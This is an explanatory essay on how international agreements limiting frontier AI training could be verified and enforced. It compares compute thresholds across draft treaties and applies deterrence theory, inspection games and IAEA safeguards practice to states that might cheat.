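# Deterrence versus compliance as goals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements

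## What an agreement on frontier AI would forbid and how it would be checked

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty in which states limit the size or capability of AI systems that anyone on their territory may build. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Several research groups have drafted such agreements, mostly because they fear that a future system could escape human control or upset the military balance between states. As with other arms control agreements, a state could sign any of these and then cheat. Enforcement can pursue either of two goals. Deterrence aims to prevent prohibited development, while compliance aims to get a state that is breaking the rules to change its conduct. These goals call for different inspections, penalties and timing.

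### Training, running and counting chips

Developers train a modern AI system by feeding it enormous quantities of text and other data while a program gradually adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do.

Training produces a file of weights. Running the model, called inference, means loading that file onto chips and having the system answer questions or carry out tasks. A training run costs far more than a single use of the finished model. The drafts' main prohibitions apply to training because that is where new capabilities come from, and most of the drafts would let people keep using existing models. The file can be copied like any other, so closing the building where a model was trained does not eliminate the model.

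Training needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information and can cross borders unnoticed, but computing power comes from physical chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, bases its whole scheme on these chips, because they are expensive and specialised and a frontier project needs thousands of them.

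Very few firms can make frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, describes the supply chain. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Inspectors who monitored these few plants could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Chips that buyers already own are harder to track, though the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

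### Where four proposals draw the line

A compute threshold turns the chip count into a rule. It is an amount of computation above which the agreement restricts or bans the training of an AI system. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

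where tokens are the fragments of text that the model trains on. A model with 100 billion weights, all of them active, and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes 10,000 chips, and reaching 10^27 takes a million. The threshold therefore affects how large a facility inspectors have to find, although a violator willing to wait can use fewer chips for longer.

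Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the thresholds in the four complete proposals they examined. One is by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Processing speed banned above |
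|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The strictest of these would forbid training runs smaller than those that produced some models the public already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so under their ceiling nobody could train either model again from scratch. They also set a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a finished model. And they forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside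 a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow both models, since they would ban only training runs at least twice as large. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would let developers train well beyond the 2025 open models, up to a ceiling of 10^27, which is 200 times the computation behind gpt-oss-120B, but would require a licence for runs above 10^25. Developers seldom publish training computation for their largest systems, so it is hard to say whether any model in use today has crossed 10^27. The separate limits on processing speed correspond to clusters of very roughly 10,000 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 100,000 for Aguirre.

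A thousandfold gap between drafts with such similar aims reflects how little anybody knows about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and say it is why they set their threshold low. Computation is also only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a few years from now will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^24 today, perhaps much more. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models over time. The parties could keep lowering it, but each time they did, more people could afford to break the rule. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs, though policing research is much more intrusive than policing a stock of chips.

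### From the rule to the response

Once the parties have agreed on rules, each state declares the AI chips and data centres on its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to bring most existing computing capacity under control when a state joins. Factory records and chip tracking then cover chips made later.

Inspectors would check whether the declarations are accurate. Scher and colleagues would gather the chips into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access to them, at least until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can do part of the monitoring. The inspectors' first job is to tell whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. To do so, they can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun jobs the operator has declared to see whether the results match. Most drafts also include challenge inspections, which are short-notice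 visits to sites the inspecting side picks. Seven of the eight proposals and verification studies that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors.

Someone must then judge whether the inspectors' findings amount to a breach. A rack of chips missing from a register could be a clerical error or the start of a weapons programme. Under the scheme proposed by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, so the two states best placed to break the rules would sit on the body that administers them. Each also keeps the right to check the other by its own means, on the reasoning that neither would trust an international body's word on a matter this serious.

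The final step is the response to a violation, which in this draft ranges from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a project by other means. Less has been written about responses than about chips and cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should follow and what it would take to deter a violator.

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping the agreement, and it can be unilateral or cooperative. Unilateral verification needs no permission. Satellites can photograph buildings anywhere, and large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Intelligence services can also recruit sources or intercept communications. Cooperative verification depends on the inspected state, or companies there, to grant access or provide data. Inspectors need visas and access to buildings, analysts of electricity records need the utility's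 data, and surveillance aircraft need permission to enter the state's airspace (unless they fly covertly).

Overhead images, which can be taken unilaterally, are often enough to identify a data centre, at least if it draws more than about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. They do not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out generally requires access to the site, which is more informative but which a state that decides to cheat can refuse just when other states most want it, though the refusal is itself a signal. Unilateral methods are also the main way to find undeclared sites, but the drafts vary in how well they provide for this. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes any of the listed measures for detecting hidden capacity, such as satellite surveillance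 or protection for whistleblowers.

### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

No treaty limits the size or capability of the AI systems a state may build, and current talks do not aim to produce one.

An agreement on frontier AI would mean little without the United States and China, and the two are now talking. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations, the first within their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House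 now says "super intelligence" where Beijing says AI. The sentences that set up the dialogue contain no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties.

The follow-up has been modest. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but no public account of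 that meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

Observers do not expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two countries also remain at odds over chips. Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced processors two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, and on 4 December Beijing warned against a "technological iron curtain", as News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports. The United States imposes these controls without any agreement with China.

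People also sometimes mention the White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories include SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. NDTV Profit reported at the signing that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It places no obligation on any state, so it offers no model for how one government should respond when another cheats.

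### An undeclared data centre

Suppose a treaty like the strictest draft were in force, and inspectors acting on a tip found 10,000 H100-equivalents running in a warehouse that the host government had never declared. By the arithmetic above, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

If enforcement is meant to prevent forbidden projects, it has already failed by the time inspectors find a forbidden data centre, and the urgent questions are what the chips have trained and where the model file is now. If enforcement is meant to bring a state back into compliance, the discovery is a fairly good result, but most of the work remains, including cutting the power, registering the chips and settling what the government stands to lose if it refuses. A treaty's drafters would have to decide in advance which goal enforcement should serve.

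## Deterrence and compliance defined

The goal of deterrence is to keep prohibited AI development from happening. A state or treaty body can pursue it by threatening punishment, withholding the chips a project needs, or stopping the project partway. The goal of compliance is to change a violator's conduct, and it also applies to a state that is only drifting away from the rules.

The word "compliance" is confusing because states end up following the rules if enforcement achieves either goal. People often use it to mean only that a state's conduct matches the rules, whatever the reason, but "adherence" is a better word for that. A state might adhere because it fears sanctions, because it has no chips, or because it never wanted a larger model. In the last case, enforcement had no effect, so a record of perfect adherence does not show that an agreement's enforcement works.

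### Deterrence and compellence

The two goals resemble a pair of ideas from nuclear strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling used "deterrence" for threats that keep an adversary from starting something, and chose "compellence" for threats that make an adversary do something.

To deter someone, a party makes a threat, prepares to carry it out and waits. In Schelling's example, a driver blocks the road with his car, leaving the other driver to decide whether to crash. If the other driver wants the blocking car to move, he has a harder task, because he has to convince its owner that he will crash into it otherwise.

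Deterrence also has no deadline. The threat stands for as long as the adversary holds back, ideally forever. Compellence needs a realistic deadline. As Schelling put it, "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." Without a deadline, the adversary has no reason to give way now because it can always do so later.

If a deterrent threat works, nobody carries it out. A state that wants to compel often has to start inflicting harm and continue until the adversary yields. It must then be able and willing to stop the harm, or the adversary gains nothing by yielding. Deterrence also needs an assurance, since "one more step and I shoot" only works on someone who believes he won't be shot if he stands still. But this assurance is easier to believe than the one a compelling state gives, because every day without shooting confirms it.

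The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both. The United States warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet Union put them there anyway. President Kennedy could then no longer just wait, so he ordered a naval blockade. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but it left the Soviet government to choose between turning its ships back and risking a clash. Schelling thought the American demand was fairly easy to enforce because the United States knew what it wanted, the Soviet Union was able to do it, and it was reasonably clear how long this would take and how to check it. He contrasted this with the bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, when the United States may not have known how much control North Vietnam had over the Vietcong or which kinds of support mattered most. An order to shut down one data centre at a known address is like the Cuban demand. A demand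 that a government end all secret AI work on its territory is closer to the Vietnamese one, since the government might not know of every team.

Schelling's terms do not match the two goals exactly. The deterrence goal includes physical prevention, so sabotaging a data centre before training ends would serve it without deterring anyone. Compliance can require assistance as well as threats. A ministry that has lost track of some of its chips may need help with its records more than it needs an ultimatum, though scholars of treaties disagree about how many violations are innocent in this way.

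The two goals also overlap somewhat. Schelling observed that a threat meant to stop something already under way is partly compellence, because the threatening side has to take the initiative and set a deadline. A large training run can last for weeks or months, so many threats against AI projects would be of this mixed kind. A threat that leads the government to halt the run serves both deterrence and compliance, whereas an air strike that halts it serves only deterrence, because the government still wants the model and may start again elsewhere.

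### Punishment, denial and disruption

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (1959), and developed the idea in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Punishment means threatening to make an attacker suffer for attacking, while denial means making the attacker expect to fail. In the Cold War, nuclear bombers that could destroy Soviet cities were a threat of punishment, and troops who could hold ground in Western Europe offered some hope of denial.

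Under an AI agreement, sanctions for a forbidden training run that inspectors found would be punishment, while withholding chips would be denial. A government that expects to run short of chips may never start a project, and one that starts anyway may fail or take years longer. Strictly speaking, denial deters only the government that never starts, but it serves the deterrence goal in both cases.

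Disruption means stopping a project already under way, by sabotage, seizure or force. Unlike a chip embargo, it requires enforcers to find the project, and they must act early enough. Schelling pointed out that a failure of deterrence is final when the forbidden act is done once and for all, but an act that takes time leaves a second chance to stop it. With training, that chance lasts until the run is finished and the operators can copy the weights.

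### What regulators mean by the same words

Domestic regulators have also long debated deterrence and compliance, but they use the words differently. In *Policing of Organizational Life*, Albert Reiss (1983) described a compliance system as one that secures conformity to the law without penalising violators. He thought it appropriate where violations have serious consequences that the authorities want to prevent. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* describes a deterrence strategy as an attempt to coerce compliance by detecting and punishing as many violations as possible.

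*Compliance Without Coercion* (Reiss 1985) reviews Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of water pollution control in England, which gives a good picture of a compliance system. A 1951 Act prohibited discharges into rivers without official consent, and firms were liable even for accidents. The officers who enforced it mostly preferred bargaining to prosecution, and they negotiated with each polluter over what it could discharge and how long it had to improve. Legal penalties were light and slow to impose, so officers also bluffed about how likely and how severe punishment would be. Reiss thought that a polluter who knew the truth might well have chosen to break the law. Inspectors could not expect to bluff a major power in the same way, because it would usually know how strong a treaty's penalties were.

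Both of these regulatory systems aim at adherence but use different methods. In AI enforcement, the compliance goal is an outcome, which is that a violator changes its conduct. Enforcers can pursue it by harsh methods, including heavy sanctions if these give the violator a reason to correct the breach. Reiss associated prevention with compliance systems, but in AI enforcement it belongs to the deterrence goal. An official who checks a data centre's chips before letting it open is therefore doing compliance work in Reiss's sense while serving the deterrence goal.

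In practice, agencies mixed deterrence and compliance methods. Reiss wrote in *Organizations as Victims & Violators*, a report for the US National Institute of Justice, that compliance-based enforcement grew rapidly as American regulation expanded in the 1960s and 1970s. Inspections rose sharply in the same period, but so did administrative penalties.

One lesson from this literature does apply to treaties. According to *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation between regulators and firms depends partly on firms caring enough about future dealings to give up short-term gains from evasion. An English factory expected to deal with the water authority for decades, but a state that thought a forbidden model would give it a lasting military lead might care much less about future inspections.

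### What verification is for

Verification can serve three purposes. It can detect violations, it can deter them, and it can let honest states show that they are honest.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise detection in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they write that verification works "typically by detecting violations". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also includes deterrence. Its report on AI in drones and other military machines defines verification mechanisms as tools that ensure compliance by "discouraging or detecting" forbidden uses. A third purpose, demonstrating compliance, is clearest in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They describe verification as an exchange between a Prover, which tries to show that it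 is keeping the agreement, and a Verifier, which weighs the evidence. In some agreements every state has to be both Prover and Verifier.

Detection serves both goals, because enforcers must know about a project before they can disrupt it or press a government to end it. The prospect of detection can deter violations even if inspectors never find anything, because a government considering cheating may decide against it if it thinks inspectors would probably catch it.

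Demonstrating honesty serves deterrence indirectly. When two rivals suspect each other of cheating, each has a reason to cheat, and proof of honesty weakens that reason. Harack and colleagues compare the situation without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties miss out on a mutually beneficial deal because neither can rely on the other. Demonstrating honesty is more important for compliance, because a state under sanctions has little reason to dismantle a forbidden project if it cannot prove afterwards that it has done so.

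Scher and Thiergart describe one form such proof could take. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets the verifier check the entries, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, a site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% of the chip's rated speed, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. If the operator can account for 700,000 chip-hours of ordinary customer use, the remaining 20,000 could have produced about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, far below a ceiling of 10^24.

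This argument covers only chips that the verifier knows about, so a state could still run a forbidden project on other chips. It also requires openness that security services dislike, because the access that proves a state's honesty may expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### How the goals change an agreement's design

The table sets out what each goal implies for the main choices that a treaty's drafters face.

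| Design choice | Deterrence goal | Compliance goal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Prohibited development does not happen | The violator stops, corrects the breach and stays within the rules |
| When detection must come | Before the project yields the forbidden capability, if enforcers mean to stop it; later detection can still support punishment | While the violator can still undo the breach |
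| Size of penalties | Large enough to outweigh the expected gain from cheating | Large enough to make continuing worse than stopping, and affordable for the enforcers for as long as the pressure lasts |
| Whether penalties lift on correction | Not entirely, or cheating costs too little | Yes, and the violator must believe in advance that they will |
| Evidence that triggers action | None for withholding chips; proof of a breach for punishment; perhaps only strong suspicion for disruption | Signs of a problem for an inquiry; a finding of breach for pressure; proof of correction for relief |

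Success is harder to observe under the deterrence goal. Schelling noted that nobody could be sure whether NATO had deterred the Soviet Union from conquering Western Europe, since Soviet leaders could always say they had never meant to. Similarly, if inspectors of an AI agreement find no forbidden training run in ten years, the threat may have worked, nobody may have wanted to cheat, or the inspectors may have missed a violation. Under the compliance goal, there is at least a known breach, and observers can see whether it ends.

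The penalties differ because a state does not have to carry out a deterrent threat that works. It can threaten something wildly disproportionate, limited mainly by whether others believe it. Pressure on an existing violator, by contrast, burdens the state applying it from the first day. A government that cuts off trade to close one data centre also hurts its own exporters, and it has to bear that for months, perhaps years. Threatening a penalty so large that the state would never impose it does not help, because the violator can carry on and wait.

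A low standard of proof can weaken deterrence. It would punish more states that cheat, but also more honest ones, and a government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Disruption may have to begin before there is proof, because waiting may let the project finish. Efforts to secure compliance can begin with much weaker evidence, since asking a state for an explanation does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

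### Four cases

A ban on exporting chips is denial, so it serves the deterrence goal. A government can impose one without a violation, inspectors or even an agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong export controls, together with very good security around model weights, might let the United States control frontier development through its own domestic law, at least for a while. But a government could use the same ban for other purposes. If it imposed the ban because a state had broken a treaty, the ban would also be punishment. If it promised to resume sales once inspectors had access to a suspect site, it would be pursuing the compliance goal. The ban's purpose therefore depends on why it began and what would end it. A permanent ban gives the target no reason to behave better, because better behaviour would not end the ban.

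Suppose several governments sanction state A mainly to warn state B. Because the purpose is to deter B, the sanction may succeed even if A never changes its conduct. Schelling gave this reason for reprisals in general. They cannot undo the deed, but they can make it unprofitable enough to discourage "the same opponent or anyone else" from repeating it. Someone judging the sanction only by whether A dismantled its data centre would call it a failure, perhaps wrongly. They could also mistake a failure for a success, if A gave in but B concluded that the violation had been worth the sanction.

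A sanction that ends once A has dismantled a cluster of chips clearly serves the compliance goal. A knows what to do, and inspectors can count the chips as they leave. It helps if the sanction is related to the breach, such as a halt in chip deliveries, because it then also shows A what those imposing it want. Even if A complies fully, it may be too late for the deterrence goal. If the cluster had already finished training a forbidden model, A could give up every chip and keep the weights on a drive. The sanction would still be worthwhile because A would lose the means to train a successor.

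If the goal is compliance, an inspection that finds nothing leaves nothing to correct, though it might confirm that an earlier offender has reformed. Its value for deterrence depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a hidden project. Suppose other states put the chance of such a project at 10%. If the inspection would detect a hidden project half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would detect nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for AI inspections. The inspection may also have prevented a violation, if the government expected the visit and decided not to risk it.

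### Where the goals conflict

One measure can often serve both goals. A sanction that is sure to follow a violation and sure to end once the violation is corrected discourages states from cheating and gives a state that has cheated a reason to stop. But reliable relief also makes cheating less risky. A state could start a forbidden project, see how far it gets and stop when inspectors arrive, having lost little except the money it spent.

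Drafters could reduce this problem by splitting the penalty. One part would end once the violator corrected the violation, and another, such as a fine or a long period of closer inspection, would remain. Schelling cites a brutal example, the British bombing of Arab villages in reprisal for raids. According to the British air commander Lord Portal, the bombing stopped once the tribe agreed to end its raids, but the tribe also had to pay a fine and hand over hostages. Ending the bombing rewarded submission, the fine punished the earlier raids, and the hostages gave the British a way to enforce the terms without bombing again. A modern agreement could use money or chips held in escrow as a guarantee instead of hostages.

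Amnesties raise a similar conflict. Schelling notes that libraries and tax offices offer them because people are more willing to return books or pay back taxes if they expect forgiveness. If an AI agreement forgave states that declared hidden chips, it would probably bring more chips under inspection. But if states expected another amnesty in five years, hiding chips would seem fairly safe. An amnesty offered only once, when a state joins, would keep most of the benefit.

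The goals also conflict over publicity. A state that gives in to a demand appears to submit, whereas a state that was deterred can say it never planned to cheat. Schelling therefore saw some advantage in making demands privately or a little vaguely, so that the other government could comply without humiliation. This is good advice for securing compliance, but it can weaken deterrence, because state B learns very little from a quiet settlement with state A, and other parties may suspect that A escaped any penalty.

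The most dangerous conflict between the two goals is probably over timing. Compliance calls for a warning and a deadline, while deterrence may call for immediate action. If the government with the undeclared warehouse had 30 days to register it and the chips kept running, they could perform ten times as much computation as the strictest draft allows for a training run. A shorter deadline might leave too little time for an honest correction. Drafters could address this by requiring a freeze first. Operators can switch off a data centre in hours, and inspectors on site can confirm it, so a government that wants to settle the matter has little reason to refuse. The slower questions of registration, penalties and what the chips had been training could then wait without giving the project more time to run.

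## Deterring violations by the threat of punishment

A threat of punishment works if a government expects cheating to leave it worse off than keeping the rules would. That depends on how much the forbidden model is worth to it, how heavy the penalty is, and how early inspectors are likely to find the project.

### When cheating does not pay

Let G be what the government gains if the violation succeeds, and L what it loses if inspectors catch it in time. Let p be the probability of timely detection, meaning that inspectors find the project before it yields the forbidden capability. A government that keeps the rules gains and loses nothing. One that breaks them loses L with probability p and otherwise gains G, so its average result is

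(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means that G is smaller than p × (G + L), or

p > G / (G + L).

If the penalty is L = 5 and the model is worth 10, inspectors need a better than 0.67 chance of finding the project in time. If the model is worth 100, they need a better than 0.95 chance.

This assumes that discovery ends the project, because someone shuts it down or the government gives it up. If inspectors find the project only after the model is built, the violator keeps G and also suffers the penalty. Its average result is then G − p × L, so deterrence requires p × L to exceed G. Since p cannot be more than 1, that is impossible whenever G is larger than L. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, a government certain to be caught still gains 5 overall.

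| Gain G | Penalty L | Detection in time: p must exceed | Detection too late: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | no p is enough |
| 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 | no p is enough |
| 100 | 20 | 0.83 | no p is enough |
| 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Any real inspection system would catch some projects early and others late. Suppose the violator gains 10 from completing a model and loses 5 if punished, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the project in time and a 40% chance of finding it too late. The violator gets the model half the time, for an average gain of 5, and is punished 90% of the time, for an average loss of 4.5. It still comes out slightly ahead, even though it is nearly always caught. Finding a project that inspectors would otherwise have missed lowers the violator's payoff by 5 if they find it late, but by 15 if they find it early, because the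 violator also loses the model. Inspectors therefore deter violations much more by finding projects early than by finding them after they are finished.

The late case matters especially for AI because other states could probably never verify that a violator had deleted every copy of its model, as Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026). The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. The line between "late" and "in time" is also blurry, because if inspectors stop a training run at 80%, the violator still has a partly trained model that may already be quite useful.

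### The inspection game

So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, based partly on how much cheating they expect. The standard way to study this is the inspection game, which Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe in *Inspection games in arms control*. It has two players, an inspector who checks whether a legal obligation is being kept and an inspected party who may want to break it. Each takes the other's plans into account.

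Melvin Dresher's early version, from the 1960s, was about when to inspect. Suppose inspectors can make one visit in two months, and the state can see whether they have made it. If they always visit in the first month, the state cheats in the second, and if they always wait, it cheats in the first. If catching a violation helps the inspectors as much as missing one hurts them, their best plan is to visit in the first month with probability one third and otherwise wait until the second. Dresher assumed that one side's loss was the other's gain. Michael Maschler dropped that assumption because both sides may prefer that there be no violations.

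A single round of the game can show the effect of penalties. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the state's payoff and the second is the inspector's. A visit always catches a violation in time but lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and a missed violation lowers it by 10.

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the rules | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| State violates | −5, −1 | 10, −10 |

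No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the state keeps the rules, so the visits waste money and the inspector stops them. The state then starts cheating, and the visits resume. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. The state is indifferent when the inspector visits with probability G / (G + L), here 0.67, which is the threshold from the deterrence condition. The inspector is indifferent when the state cheats one time in ten, because the inspector loses ten times as much from a missed violation as from a visit.

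If the penalty rises from 5 to 20, the inspector can keep the state indifferent by visiting only a third of the time. The state still cheats one time in ten, because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), where he proved, using police and speeding drivers, that a heavier penalty lowers the rate of enforcement and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. In the example, inspectors therefore catch less of the cheating, and the chance of a successful violation in any round rises from about 3% to about 7%.

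Tsebelis thought most writers on deterrence missed this because they treated the police as a risk that stays the same whatever people do. He allowed that a heavier fine may well reduce speeding until the police notice and relax. Rewards for good conduct have the same weakness. If an AI agreement gave compliant states access to shared computing power, for instance, inspectors would relax too. Cheaper inspection does lower the rate of cheating in this game. If a visit cost 0.5 instead of 1, the state would cheat one time in twenty.

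The result does not hold in every setting. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco objected that the players meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objected that there are more than two of them. Both objections apply to treaties, where the same governments deal with each other for decades and many of them are watching. The result also assumes that inspecting every time would be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a visit finds a hidden project only 90% of the time, and a state gains 100 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if it is caught. The state will then cheat even if inspectors come every time, because the chance of detection must exceed 95% to deter it. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers that threshold to 83%, and regular visits can then deter cheating. When the gain is as large as a decisive lead in AI, inspections may well have no effect unless penalties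 are heavy.

An inspector who can commit in advance avoids this problem. Suppose the inspector announces that it will visit in 70% of months, chosen at random, and the state believes it. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, cheating would bring the state −0.5 on average, so it always keeps the rules. The inspector also does better, since it spends 0.7 a month on visits instead of losing 1 on average. A heavier penalty is then useful, because raising L to 20 lets the inspector deter cheating with visits in only 35% of months. Maschler introduced this idea of the inspector as leader, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, concluded that it applies naturally to inspection.

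An announced inspection rate is hard to stick to, because once the state behaves, visits look wasteful and become a target for budget cuts. An AI agreement could therefore fix the rate in its text, fund it years ahead and let both sides check that the dates are random. Intelligence services are closer to Tsebelis's police, since they move people each year to whatever looks most worrying. Committing in advance also has a limit when visits are scarce. In Maschler's version, the state behaves only while some visits remain, so a yearly quota that the state can watch run out is a bad design.

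### How early is early enough

Nuclear inspectors have had to define "timely" in numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from reactors and fuel plants to make bombs. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. Its 2022 glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

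It then estimates conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

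Inspection schedules follow from these estimates. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. It allowed itself longer in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. These goals only roughly match conversion times. A state with plutonium metal could have finished the parts for a weapon about three weeks before the one-month goal ran out, though it would still have had to assemble them.

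An AI agreement could use the same method, with the compute threshold in place of the significant quantity and training time in place of conversion time. Reaching the strictest draft's ceiling would take almost ten months on 100 H100s and about three days on 10,000. A monthly check would therefore be enough for small hidden clusters, but inspectors would need nearly continuous monitoring to catch a large one, and anyone who wanted to stop the run would have to act within hours of the alarm. The pessimistic assumption also seems right for AI, since a government could prepare its data and test its code on a small scale before breaking any rule.

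When the IAEA checks a site's material accounts, it designs its sampling for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. By the deterrence condition, a 90% chance is enough as long as the gain is less than nine times the loss, while a 20% chance is enough only if the gain is less than a quarter of the loss. But these percentages describe statistical tests on declared material and don't measure the chance of finding a secret plant, which is the closer parallel to an undeclared data centre.

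### Whether anyone would punish

Everything so far assumes that a state caught cheating will suffer L. The American strategist Fred Iklé questioned this in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection, What?*, when the debate on disarmament was mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé pointed out that the risk of discovery alone will not deter a government. It has to fear that it will lose more from other states' response than it gained by cheating, and those states may find reasons to do nothing.

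In March 1935 Germany openly announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade, so detecting the violation was not a problem. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% as large as its own.

Doubts about punishment lower L in the deterrence condition. If the penalty is 20 and the gain is 10, deterrence requires only a one-in-three chance of timely detection. But if the government thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that others will impose the penalty, the expected penalty falls to 5 and the required chance of timely detection rises to two in three. The prospect of late discovery would then not deter the government, because the expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

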